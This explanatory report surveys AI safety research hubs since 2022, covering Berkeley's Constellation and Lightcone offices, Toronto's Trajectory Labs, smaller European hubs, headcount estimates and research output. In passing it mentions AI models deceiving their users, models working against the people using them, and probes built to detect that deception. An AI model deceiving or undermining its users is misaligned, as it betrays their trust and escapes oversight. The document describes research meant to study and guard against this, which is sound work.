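# AI safety research hubs worldwide since 2022: locations, funding and exchange

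## What is an AI safety hub, and what existed before 2022?

An AI safety hub is a centre where researchers from several organisations share a workplace, events and contacts while they work on the risks of artificial intelligence. In the summer of 2022, the two main hubs in Berkeley, California, were close to the same metro station. Hubs have since opened in London, Cambridge, Toronto, Singapore, Cape Town and other cities, and researchers travel to them for stays of a few weeks to two years.

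AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Technical researchers try to understand what happens inside a neural network (interpretability), test whether a model can do dangerous things (evaluations), train models to pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment), or design safeguards that hold even when a model works against the people using it (control). Others work on law, policy and company practice, which is usually called AI governance. People in the field disagree about whether some work, such as making chatbots harder to trick into harmful answers, counts as AI safety, and the headcounts below depend heavily on the definition used.

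### What a hub does, and what it is not

A hub provides desks, meeting rooms and other people to work alongside. Its users might include a four-person nonprofit too small to lease an office, an independent researcher living on a grant, an employee whose colleagues all work in another city, and a training programme that needs space for thirty people for three months. The hub's tenants are the organisations and programmes that work there under their own management. The hub's staff also organise talks, workshops and dinners, where newcomers can meet people who might later hire or supervise them.

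The small size of most technical AI safety organisations helps explain the demand for shared offices. For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) listed every such organisation he could find and estimated its staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two half-time workers as one. More than half of the 67 active organisations had five FTEs or fewer. Some of these are university groups that already have offices, but many of the rest are start-ups and small nonprofits, for which sharing an office is cheaper and less lonely than leasing their own.

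Several other kinds of institution do AI safety work in one place but are not hubs, because each is built around one employer rather than many. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, is a university centre with its own researchers and students, and visitors join its work instead of bringing a separate organisation along. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety team whose members answer to the company. The UK AI Security Institute is a government AI safety institute, a state body that tests AI systems or studies their risks. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, written in 2024 by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes the British institute as a kind of start-up inside a government department, with £100 million in funding and a remit to evaluate models before and after release.

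Unlike a hub, a local discussion group needs no premises, and its members mostly study or work elsewhere. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team is an example, although McAleese credited it with five full-time equivalents (FTEs) of technical research, so it can be hard to distinguish a club from a research group.

It can also be hard to distinguish a hub from a research organisation. In 2022 Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit, ran the Constellation office and also did its own research there. FAR.AI, another research organisation, has an office in Berkeley called FAR Labs, which takes outside members. Both offices are hubs because people from other organisations work in them, regardless of who runs them.

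Three kinds of programme bring people to hubs, but their names don't reliably show which kind they are. A fellowship is a fixed-term research programme with a mentor, usually paid and usually for people entering the field. MATS, which began in Berkeley as SERI MATS, is a well-known example. A visiting programme brings a researcher to a hub for a fixed stay to continue existing work, though Constellation calls the participants in its programme "visiting fellows". A residency is a stay at a centre built around the researcher's own agenda, lasting from some weeks to two years. Companies also use the word "residency". *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists an Anthropic Residency, which pays senior technical people to do research at the company for between six weeks and six months. Because this residency is at a company, it is not evidence of movement between hubs.

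### Berkeley and Oxford in 2022

The best description of Berkeley at the time is a visitors' guide that ES and Vaidehi (2022), two members of the local effective altruism community, wrote that summer. Effective altruism is a movement to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and many of its members had come to see AI as the most pressing risk. The guide lists Redwood Research, CHAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone Infrastructure in Berkeley. OpenAI and Anthropic had offices across the bay in San Francisco.

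Two offices served this community. Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs the web forum LessWrong, operated one for alignment researchers, community organisers and other individuals. About 40 people worked there in a given week, and about 140 had access. The other, Constellation, catered more to the staff of organisations. Both were hubs in the full sense, so hubs existed before the wave of openings since 2022.

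Both offices chose their members selectively, and ES and Vaidehi warned that rejected applicants might never learn why. They left out the addresses and the application link. A visitor's best way in was an invitation from a member, which favoured people who already knew somebody. A private room near the offices cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month. Foreigners could visit under a visa waiver if their country qualified, but could not work without a visa that permitted it. Those who needed a visitor visa might wait months for one.

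People came anyway, especially in summer. SERI MATS and the EA Communications Fellowship both ran in Berkeley in 2022 and drew participants "from all over", according to the guide. So many visitors had arrived by July that it was unclear, when the guide was written, how much of the calendar of events would continue after the programmes ended. This seasonal flow to one place was hardly exchange between hubs, because so few other hubs existed.

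The guide attributes Berkeley's role as a hub to founders who happened to settle there and to funders. A commenter thought that, of the organisations the guide named as local foundations, only the Center for Applied Rationality had started in the Bay Area, while MIRI and the charity evaluator GiveWell had moved there to be nearer their donors. He added that the region would have been a sensible choice anyway because so many companies there were building AI. If he is right, money and industry drew organisations from elsewhere, and a city that has neither may find it harder to repeat what Berkeley did.

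Oxford was the other established centre. It got much of its standing from the Future of Humanity Institute, a university institute that opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. McAleese estimated its technical safety staff at about ten. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which he dates from 2018, also began in Oxford.

AI safety research also took place outside these two cities. McAleese's list includes groups active by 2022 at MIT, Stanford, New York University, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Peking University. A doctoral student at any of these could do AI safety research without going to Berkeley. But Berkeley, unlike most of these places, had a building full of people from other organisations working on AI safety.

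### How many people work in the field

McAleese estimated that about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on AI safety in 2022, 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work. His estimate for September 2025 was about 1,100, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. He found organisations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that compiles reports from the web, and estimated each one's staff from its website. Where only part of an organisation's work concerned AI safety, he guessed the fraction. His non-technical totals differ slightly between the text (49 organisations and 500 FTEs) and the table (45 and 489).

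The near-tripling may overstate the growth. McAleese estimates that the non-technical field grew by about 30% a year, which would have turned 100 people in 2022 into about 220 by 2025, but he counted 500. Some of the gap may reflect a real burst of hiring. His data show growth picking up around 2023, and the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300 between his two counts. But his later list includes bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, which were active well before 2022, so he probably also used broader criteria the second time. The technical figures are more consistent. His estimate of 21% annual growth would turn 300 people into roughly 530, compared with the 604 he found.

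Both totals are probably too low. A CHAI researcher objected in the comments that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which left out academics who do the same work under another label. The researcher also estimated that CHAI had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with 10 in the table. McAleese accepted the general point, and other readers named organisations he had never come across.

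The companies account for a large part of the shortfall. McAleese's tables give OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic 105 FTEs between them, and xAI none. For a column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the London firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 full-time safety staff at those four companies. Replacing McAleese's 105 with 373 would raise his total by about a quarter. Glass.ai defined safety staff broadly, including bug-bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the number was too low, but none offered a better one.

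China is harder to judge. The CHAI researcher thought the technical list omitted many Chinese groups, including some with "AI safety" in their names. Those groups may have fewer full-time posts than expected. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes almost no funding for independent AI safety work in the country, and only a handful of positions outside poorly funded doctoral study. So the people McAleese missed in China are perhaps mostly academics and state employees.

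McAleese also overcounted some organizations. He listed 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. He listed ten at the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that has no staff, according to a contractor who looked into it a few months later.

That contractor was working on what should become a better count, a survey commissioned by MATS in spring 2026 that covers every organisation in the field, with the headcount and annual spending of each. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes the work. The data come almost entirely from public information and show the field just before a large inflow of new money. The contractor expected MATS to publish a formal report before the end of 2026, but as of December it does not appear to be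 out, so McAleese's 1,100 remains the figure to use, as a rough lower bound for 2025.

The survey will also have counting problems. One man held senior positions at four organisations because he had helped to fund them, so a careless count would include him four times. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative handles expenses for 26 research groups, some of which have nothing to do with AI. Non-Trivial, a scholarship programme for young researchers, spends perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort on AI risk, and it is not obvious that this share should be included in the total. The count omits contractors, including the person doing the counting.

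McAleese's table also doesn't show how many researchers work from hubs. It lists Constellation with 18 FTEs and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), together with related programmes, with 10. But most people who work from these hubs are employed by other organisations, and he counted them under their employers, if at all.

### What "exchange between hubs" can mean

People who run or fund hubs often speak of exchange between them, which can mean at least four things: researchers moving between hubs, researchers at different hubs writing papers together, mentors working with programmes in more than one place, and research topics spreading from one hub to another. Any of these can happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

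The most obvious kind of exchange is researchers moving between hubs. Showing it requires knowing where a researcher worked before and after a stay, but a hub's list of visitors records only the stay. A person who comes from a university with no hub nearby, spends three months in London and goes home has not moved between hubs.

Public records of joint papers can be used to draw a co-authorship network, a graph that links researchers or institutions that have written a paper together. But authors usually list their employer or university as their affiliation, and seldom the hub where they worked. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compiled a large collection of AI safety papers in the usual way, organisation by organisation, from university centres, companies and the UK AI Security Institute. Mapping links between hubs from such data would also require knowing which organisations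 were tenants of each hub, and in which years. Otherwise, two tenants of the same hub who write a paper together would look the same as two organisations on different continents.

Mentors are a less obvious but possibly important channel of exchange between hubs. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders (a separate project from the survey of organisations) and concluded that the field is short of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Fellowships in different cities may well share supervisors as a result. Comparing the programmes' mentor lists would show how often that happens, but not whether anybody travelled, since a mentor in Berkeley can supervise a fellow in Cape Town by video call.

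Topics are the hardest to trace. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a post of December 2026, Garg collected the projects and mentor streams that four fellowships advertised and labelled each by research theme. This can show that two programmes favour the same subject at the same time, but it reveals little about how that came about. A history would help more, but histories of the field depend on what their compilers collected. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) plots the events in each line of research by year, but warns that the height of the curve reflects how densely the author gathered material, not how much work people did.

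Researchers at two hubs can also arrive at the same topic because they read the same document. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was circulated to a steering committee that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, and to every participant in the conference behind it, including dozens of researchers from universities and AI companies. If researchers in London and Singapore both take up a priority from that list, their projects will look alike even if the two groups have never met. Showing that a topic passed from one hub to the other would require dates, and preferably the name of the person who carried it.

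## Where have hubs opened since 2022?

AI safety hubs have opened since 2022 in North America, Europe, Asia, Africa and Australia. The widest list is *In-person AI safety communities* (2026), a directory that Alignment Ecosystem Development maintains on AISafety.com and last updated on 30 March 2026. Its roughly 200 entries range from Discord servers to student societies. Only about ten clearly describe a shared workplace that was open at the time, so a city with an AI safety group usually has no AI safety office.

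The table below includes a centre if people from more than one organisation can work there, if AI safety is at least part of its purpose, and if there is no sign that it opened before 2022. It omits Constellation in Berkeley and the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, because both were already open by then. The EA Hotel gives free board and lodging to people working on AI safety and other causes, and usually houses 10 to 20 of them. Pause House, also in Blackpool, is for people campaigning to pause AI development.

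The table also leaves out offices with a single employer. FAR.AI opened one in Singapore in July 2026, according to the press release *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026). In November GovAI (2026), the Centre for the Governance of AI, announced a permanent office in Washington. (GovAI says it was founded at Yale in 2016, not in Oxford, while McAleese gives the year as 2018.) With such offices excluded, the table has no hub in Washington, although the forum post *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* names it as one of five places where most AI safety talent is found, along with San Francisco, Berkeley, London and Oxford.

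| Continent | City | Hub | Opened | Type | Last dated sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Berkeley | FAR Labs | March 2023 | Shared office | March 2026 |
| North America | Toronto | Trajectory Labs | January 2025 | Shared office and events space | May 2026 |
| North America | San Francisco | Mox | By March 2026 | Shared office and incubator, partly for AI safety | March 2026 |
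| Europe | London | London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) | By March 2025 | Shared office | March 2026 |
| Europe | Cambridge | Meridian | By March 2026 | Shared office that also takes visiting researchers | March 2026 |
| Europe | Zurich | PEAKS | By March 2026 | Shared office, partly for AI safety | Spring 2026 |
| Europe | Belgrade | Belgrade AI Safety | By March 2026 | Low-cost shared office | March 2026 |
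| Europe | Moscow | Monoid AI Safety Hub | By March 2026 | Space for mathematics and AI safety | March 2026 |
| Asia | Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Hub | By March 2026 | Shared office and events space | March 2026 |
| Africa | Cape Town | AI Safety Cape Town | By March 2026 | Shared office with courses and events | March 2026 |
| Oceania | Sydney | Sydney AI Safety Space | By March 2026 | University office | March 2026 |

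"By" before a date means the hub had opened by then, possibly years earlier. The FAR Labs date comes from FAR AI's *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, and the Trajectory Labs date comes from its own announcement.

The last column matters more to anyone planning a visit. Most of these hubs were probably still open in late 2026, but the evidence is at least six months old, and a small office can close as soon as a lease or grant runs out.

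### Trajectory Labs in Toronto

Toronto had a smaller AI safety office before Trajectory Labs. In August 2023, Open Philanthropy made a grant for a one-year lease on an office where roughly fifteen people could work on AI safety and hold events (*Effective Altruism Canada — Toronto Coworking Space*). Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

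That lease would have expired in the second half of 2024. Trajectory Labs, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy also funds, began operating in downtown Toronto on 1 January 2025 with room for about 30 people. It looks like a successor to the earlier office at twice the size, although neither the grant page nor the announcement links the two.

Membership of Trajectory Labs is free, but people have to apply. Members can use the office at any hour and have lunch together twice a week. More than 30 people had access when Trajectory Labs was announced, though fewer may have come in regularly. At Lightcone's Berkeley office in 2022, fewer than a third of the people with access came in during a given week.

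The full-time AI safety workers among the members are mostly independent or work remotely for nonprofits elsewhere. The others are university students, people trying to change careers, and volunteers on related projects. Trajectory Labs gave seven members as examples:

- Anson Ho was a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI.
- Matthew Kowal was a research resident at FAR.AI, working on interpretability and on how models persuade people.
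- Jasper Timm also studied persuasion, as an independent researcher working with Apart Research, which organises hackathons.
- Rubi Hudson was a doctoral student at the University of Toronto.
- Kathrin Gardhouse led policy work at AI Governance and Safety Canada, helped lead a project at the online AI Safety Camp, and was a visiting fellow at The Future Society.
- Giles Edkins was finishing an extension of the MATS fellowship while changing careers.
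- Dan Valentine was between careers after research on AI debate and robustness.

The organisers picked these seven, so they are probably among the more established members. Only Hudson's description mentions a Toronto university. Kowal could work for an organisation with its main office in Berkeley and still have colleagues of a sort in Toronto. If the seven are at all typical, the office is mainly useful to people who have no employer or whose employer is outside Toronto.

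The most visible part of the work is two weekly event series, AI Policy Tuesdays and AI Safety Thursdays. *Toronto AI Aligners*, Trajectory Labs' Meetup page, lists the same evening schedule for both: food and introductions at 6:00, a talk with questions at 6:30, and open discussion from 7:30 to 9:00. Admission is $5, or free for students and job seekers, and anyone can watch the talk online. The events take place in the common area of an office on Adelaide Street East that belongs to Industrious, a coworking company.

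It is hard to tell how many people attend Trajectory Labs' events. Meetup showed between 3 and 21 people signed up for each of four upcoming events in 2025, but those numbers are too low because the organisers took bookings for most of them on another site, Luma. Luma lists 50 people as having attended *The Lytic Threshold*, a Thursday talk held by late May 2026. The Meetup page also gave a total of 184 past events. Some probably date from before 2025, since the Toronto group is older than the office. If all of them had taken place since the office opened, the group would have averaged more than four a week by the autumn of 2025.

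A few of the talks show research reaching Toronto from other hubs. In 2025 Shivam Arora was due to speak about linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to detect when it is being deceptive. Apollo Research, a tenant of LISA in London, had proposed using such probes earlier that year, and Arora had worked on improving them during a fellowship at LASR Labs, another London programme. This is only one talk, though, and Arora may have lived in Toronto all along.

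Trajectory Labs also provides space for weekend hackathons. Apart Research handled registration for one on forecasting AI progress, in which teams could build forecasting models, test suites or policy proposals. Trajectory Labs' *Technical AI Governance Hackathon* offered $2,000 in prizes for tools to help countries check one another's compliance with AI agreements, such as monitoring systems or proofs of compliance that keep company data private. Teams in other cities also took part in each event, working from the same brief on the same weekend.

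Trajectory Labs calls its third programme a "Peer Network" and promises "active mentorship and networking support". In practice, members meet possible mentors and collaborators as they become more involved. The announcement lists no application round, assigned mentors or count of people mentored. A fellowship like MATS gives each participant a named supervisor, so the two kinds of mentoring are hardly comparable. Informal mentoring can still work well in an office with several full-time researchers, but outsiders could not check how often it does.

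The post *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* gives a useful standard for what a hub should do, which is to house new organisations, independent researchers, students and remote employees, coordinate local groups and events, and serve as an office for university societies. Trajectory Labs clearly houses independent researchers and remote employees and runs many events, but there is no sign yet of an organisation that started there and stayed. The office was still busy in its second year. In late May 2026, it took part in Toronto Tech Week, a citywide technology industry festival, with *The Safety Portfolio*, an evening of debate about where AI safety effort should go.

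### Smaller hubs in Europe and Australia

PEAKS, in central Zurich, is the best-documented of the smaller hubs. It is open to people working on AI safety or on effective altruism more broadly, and in spring 2026 the local group invited people to an open meetup there. Zurich AI Safety's *AI Futures Unplugged* mentions "several people" working on AI safety full-time, which suggests far fewer regulars than in Toronto.

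Open Philanthropy gave Effective Altruism Switzerland a grant for a coworking space in Zurich, presumably this one, for people working on AI safety and other catastrophic risks. Covering several risks makes sense in a city where AI safety alone might not fill an office. The hosts don't always mention the other risks. PEAKS's *Apocaloptimist Movie Night*, about a screening of an AI documentary, called the place simply an AI safety coworking space.

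PEAKS also helps newcomers enter the field. The open meetup came halfway through a series of evening sessions. The first three had covered forecasts of advanced AI, its economic effects and the world after its arrival, and the next ones would cover what AI safety organisations do and how to join them. A student from ETH Zurich, where many of the local group's members are based, could attend a talk and then meet full-time researchers. This is probably more valuable in Zurich than in Berkeley, where researchers are easier to meet.

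Less is known about Belgrade, Moscow and Sydney. The *In-person AI safety communities* directory has an entry of one or two sentences for each:

- Belgrade AI Safety is a low-cost coworking space for individuals and organisations.
- Monoid, in Moscow, is a physical space for discussing mathematics and AI safety. It may be closer to a seminar room than to an office.
- The Sydney AI Safety Space gives people free desks at the University of Sydney and holds a weekly meetup.

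Cost may partly explain where hubs have opened. The Belgrade hub advertises low prices, and the Sydney hub offers free desks inside a university. Neither city has an AI safety job market like London's, so hubs there have to be affordable for people without a large employer's support.

### Cities where groups meet without an office

AI Safety Berlin has no hub of its own. Instead, it rents desks in a coworking space for a day and invites anyone interested in AI safety to use them. At its *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @Machwerk*, people could work for free from ten to five and buy lunch nearby for about €10. The group has held the same event at Techspace in Kreuzberg, where 15 people came, and at the Cambridge Innovation Center, where 27 had signed up.

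Berlin's coworking days are cheap, open to newcomers and need no lease. But a researcher can't leave a monitor on the desk or count on seeing the same colleagues on a given day, and a small organisation can't move in. The coworking days are therefore not in the table, although they do some of what a hub does.

Berlin has other shared workplaces that AI safety researchers could use, but no dedicated AI safety hub comparable to the one in Toronto. EA Forum's *Coworking spaces* lists an invitation to TEAMWORK, an office for effective altruists in general. Through a programme on AI for science and safety, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on new technologies, offers the people it funds a community hub and computing power in either Berlin or San Francisco.

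Elsewhere in continental Europe, groups meet and study but rarely seem to have premises. Paris has a community of people in technical research and governance. Amsterdam has a university group, and a national network organises meetups across the Netherlands. The student group in Groningen "runs a research hub", according to the *In-person AI safety communities* directory, which could mean office space or a research programme. In Prague, a research group at Charles University studies systems made up of many people and AIs, and the city has an annual four-day summer school, but there is little sign of a shared office.

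In Latin America, an AI safety group called a hub may not offer workspace. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub runs discussion groups, reading clubs and courses for students, and a second group in the city holds a paper-reading club at the university. In Rio de Janeiro, impactRIO calls itself an AI safety hub at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a think tank, and runs fellowships built on existing online courses. None of the three is described as offering desks for outside researchers. The same is true of some British groups. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub, for example, is a network of students and professionals, and the workplace in Cambridge is Meridian.

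The main group in Tokyo holds a monthly study session, and a separate network connects Japanese academics and companies interested in alignment. India has at least two national groups, one of which works partly through a Discord server, as well as several student societies. The closest match for Nairobi is AI Safety East Africa, which trains students, professionals and policymakers and which the directory lists as only semi-active. None of these groups advertises a shared workplace in the directory, but a one-sentence entry could leave out, for example, an office that a university lends to its students.

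### Plans that failed and places that closed

Cape Town nearly got an office in 2022, when two organisers proposed renting space there for about 25 people for six months. This was before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which ended a large source of effective altruist funding. The organisers argued that all existing offices of this kind were in the northern hemisphere, and that one in Cape Town would give people from African countries a place to work with others and people from Britain, Scandinavia or New England some sunlight between October and March. The office would have been for effective altruists in general, with AI researchers working alongside people in global health and animal welfare.

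The project never opened. One of the organisers later explained that he didn't have the capacity for something of that size, since the residencies he had attended elsewhere needed several staff. He also didn't want to compete with a fellowship in Mexico City that was aimed at the same people at the same time and had a strong team, a more established local community and an effective altruism conference nearby. He said he probably wouldn't try again, because funding had become much scarcer and he first wanted to know whether the residencies in Prague, Mexico City and Zanzibar had been worth their cost.

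Other people had doubted the location. A member of a team that had run a startup incubator in Cape Town said the city had been nice to live in but worse for their mission, because companies there tended to look to Britain and America. This person recommended Lagos, Nairobi or Johannesburg instead. Somebody familiar with Lagos warned that power cuts of up to 20 hours a day would make an office there expensive to run, but another former resident answered that a building with its own generator would solve this. The disagreement was about whom the office was for. Visitors from the north wanted reliable electricity and a pleasant winter, while a pan-African community needed a place where people from other African countries would naturally come. Cape Town later got its own hub, with a much clearer focus on AI safety.

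In March 2025, Topaz and Covarrubias (2025) asked in *Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub?* who would use a proposed office next to Harvard, ten to fifteen minutes from MIT by subway. The office had 36 desks and 24 rooms, most of them private offices, and people could have moved in by late summer or early autumn. The organisers hoped to attract primarily professionals, but also students and professors. They planned to charge organisations a standard rate, with cheaper terms for academics. They had not decided to sign the lease and wanted to see enough interest first.

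What happened next is unclear. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* includes Boston in a list of cities with a coworking space that is at least friendly to AI safety, but a commenter under the same post thought a hub in Boston was "long overdue". Both can be right if Boston has desks for AI safety people but nothing on the scale of the plan. The evidence for New York is also limited. EA Forum's *Coworking spaces* lists an announcement of an effective altruism hub there, and the announcement's title also mentions AI safety, but the listing doesn't show how many AI safety researchers used the hub or for how long.

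Munich had a hub for research, coworking and reading groups, but by March 2026 the *In-person AI safety communities* directory marked it as inactive, without giving a reason. Most small hubs probably close without a public explanation, since organisers have much more reason to announce an opening than to write about a closure. Surviving hubs are therefore easier to find than closed ones, and the table makes opening a hub look safer than it is.

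### Hubs compared with published research

The hubs are distributed quite differently from published research. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks technology research, counts AI safety papers by their authors' countries. It covers about 30,000 articles released between 2017 and 2022, around 2% of all AI research. Nearly all the hubs in the table with a known opening date opened later, so the count shows where researchers already were, not what the hubs have produced.

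The table below gives ETO's shares. "Top-cited" articles are the most-cited tenth of each year's articles. The last column is an estimate based on the other two. For example, if 12% of all articles and 20% of the top tenth had Chinese authors, then about one in six articles with Chinese authors was in the top tenth.

| Authors from | Share of all articles | Share of top-cited articles | Estimated share of their articles that were top-cited |
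|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 58% | 15% |
| Europe | 19% | 15% | 8% |
| China | 12% | 20% | 17% |

An article with authors in two countries can count for both, and some articles lack information about their authors' countries. ETO also left out papers without an English title or abstract, which probably makes China's total too low. The omission may also make the average Chinese paper look more influential than it is, since work meant for an international audience is more likely to have an English abstract.

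ETO's definition of AI safety covers much more than most hubs work on. Its prominent research clusters include algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and out-of-distribution detection (noticing when a model faces inputs unlike its training data). Some of this is close to hub tenants' work, but many tenants would call some of it AI ethics. ETO's figures fully count a researcher who audits hiring software for gender bias, though that researcher might never have heard of LISA or Constellation.

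Even with these caveats, China is the clearest case of research without hubs. Among individual countries, it ranked second to the United States in both total articles and top-cited articles. Yet the *In-person AI safety communities* directory lists an open community that helps people in China study AI safety, and a student group in Hong Kong, but no shared office. The most likely explanation is that few people there would need one. Shared offices mostly serve independent researchers and small nonprofits, while professors and doctoral students already have desks at their universities, and ChinaTalk found almost no funding for independent AI safety work in the country. The directory, which is in English, may also have missed Chinese hubs, though a hub that wanted foreign visitors would have some reason to be listed.

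The United States has the same mismatch on a smaller scale. Carnegie Mellon University, MIT and Stanford are among the biggest producers of articles in ETO's count, but the directory lists only a student club in Pittsburgh, where Carnegie Mellon is based. MIT is near the Boston office that may never have opened. In Canada, Montreal has Mila, a major AI research institute that includes David Krueger's safety group, yet *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* names Montreal as one of the North American cities with many technology workers and no hub. The Canadian hub is in Toronto, where people already ran meetups and Open Philanthropy was willing to fund an office.

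The opposite case, a hub in a place with little published research, is harder to prove from these figures. The American, European and Chinese shares add up to 71%, so at least 29% of the articles had no identified author from any of the three. That remainder combines Singapore, Australia, South Africa, Canada, Japan and India with the articles whose authors' countries are unknown. Cape Town is the most likely example, because the organisation behind its hub concentrates on courses, events and skills. Such a hub could work well for years before its members appeared in a count of papers.

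## How do the hubs in Berkeley and London work?

Constellation and FAR Labs in Berkeley and LISA in London offer their members much the same things. They differ more in how they admit people and in which companies and public bodies are nearby. The most candid account of running such a place comes from a Berkeley office that has since closed.

### The Lightcone Offices, 2021 to 2023

Lightcone Infrastructure opened its offices in August 2021 and closed them on 24 March 2023. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who ran the offices, published the messages they had written to explain the decision to members. They had started in a WeWork, a commercial shared office, because they could open there within three weeks and weren't sure researchers wanted an office. They then spent about a year looking for a permanent home, and estimated that they had paid 1.5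 times as much rent as they needed to. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. Between 500 and 600 people used the offices at some point, including guests and people who came only for a party.

Three organisations had their main office there: FAR (now FAR.AI), AI Impacts and Encultured. Independent researchers and people from SERI MATS worked alongside them.

Pace said he had wanted to invite people whose work on existential risk the Lightcone team respected, and people and organisations in good standing among effective altruists, such as those with widely read research or major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. He kept out people who would put many others off, or who had broken important norms, for example by lying or committing sexual assault. In the last year, most decisions had depended on good standing, and Pace had come to distrust that criterion because he didn't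 know of any great work by many of the people admitted under it. Under such a rule, someone can get a desk because they have a grant, and then get another grant partly because they have the desk, without anyone at the office having judged their research.

Habryka had almost the opposite regret. He felt strong social pressure to exclude people who were interesting but slightly awkward, gave in, and later thought this was "probably a terrible mistake".

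Habryka closed the office mainly because he had lost confidence in the wider movement, especially after FTX collapsed, and a hub's value depends on whether the work done there does any good. He thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that alignment researchers had helped to develop, had made chatbots easier to sell and so drawn more money into AI. He also thought that people worried about AI risk had played a large part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If he was right, an office that speeds up everyone in the field could make things worse, however well it is run. Habryka was far from certain of this, and expected that he might well return to building up the community later.

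Pace had more practical complaints. He wrote that it is hard to experiment with an office because the host has promised people desks and then mostly has to leave them alone. SERI MATS participants came for two and a half months, but he would rather have met them at a four-day workshop and invested in the best few. He also saw few new projects come out of collaborations in the office, except between people who already had a long history together.

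That last observation deserves some weight because people who run hubs usually have reason to report the opposite. But it was one man's impression of an office that was open for 19 months, and he had high hopes for it. Before it closed, he interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other members, and learned of several good effects he hadn't known about.

Lightcone went on to run Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley that mostly hosts conferences and programmes. It has 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff, whereas more than 100 people had standing access to the old offices. Asked in early 2025 what had changed, a team member said that Lighthaven charges for most things, which made the social dynamics "a lot less weird and sycophantic".

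### Constellation

Constellation, Berkeley's other shared office in 2022, stayed open and grew. It began as a Redwood Research project and was still one in June 2023, when professionals from about 20 organisations worked there, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*. Some Open Philanthropy staff also worked there, alongside people whose grant applications they might have to assess. The office now belongs to Constellation Institute, which Constellation describes as an independent nonprofit.

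Job advertisements provide the best evidence of Constellation's growth. According to one from around the end of 2024, it had 11 full-time staff and over 100 people in a typical week. The advertisement for a *Site Operations Lead* described the office as having four floors in February 2025 and five in April. By December 2026 Constellation listed 33 staff on its website, including an interim chief executive and an executive chef.

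It is less clear how many people work there now. In June 2026, Constellation's *Facilities Coordinator / Facilities Specialist* advertisement put the number at 200 to 400 people a day, while its *Expression of Interest* advertisement, online the same month, put it at over 200 a week. The second may have been out of date, or it may have left out short-term visitors. Even on the lower figure, about twice as many people use the office as did two years earlier.

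According to Constellation's *Programs*, ongoing access is for "established individuals and organizations in our network" whose work fits the mission and benefits from being near the others. This is somewhat circular, because the surest way into the network is to spend time in the building. Other people can visit briefly, including experienced professionals from other industries who are considering a move into AI safety. They can also apply for a fellowship, or for an incubator that gives founders of new organisations four months of funding and help with operations. The published rule doesn't identify who decides or include a test that applicants could check in advance.

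Participants in Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* can enter the office at any hour and get lunch and dinner every weekday. Constellation expects them to be there at least three days a week on average. Its programme managers also set up one-to-one meetings between visitors and members who might be useful to each other, a service that researchers working from home lack.

Individual members, visitors and staff of resident organisations share the building and mix partly by eating together. Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, singled out the lunches for their discussions about the future of AI.

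Constellation holds events as much to persuade and recruit outsiders as to help the researchers who work there. Guest speakers give a weekly seminar on technical research, governance, security and other topics, which lets members keep up with work outside their specialty. Constellation ran a workshop of several days on AI policy in August 2024, where participants discussed memos, and a day of technical talks for industry professionals in November 2025. Another programme brings in senior decision-makers for briefings on the risks of AI.

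Constellation's stated aim is to reduce the risk of global catastrophe from AI. The results it reports are mostly papers, jobs and praise. It claims that some papers exist only because their authors met there, and features four papers beside the claim. One is about language models passing on traits to other models through seemingly unrelated data. But Constellation doesn't say which of the four began with a meeting there, so outsiders can't check the claim.

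Alex Mallen's testimonial is more informative than most because he describes what would have happened without the Visiting Fellowship. He says he probably wouldn't have got a job at Redwood Research, at least not within the following year. Constellation chose which testimonials to publish, and none are from people whose visits led to nothing.

### FAR Labs and Mox

FAR Labs opened the same month the Lightcone Offices closed. FAR was about to lose its main office, so it probably needed a new one anyway and took enough space to share it with others.

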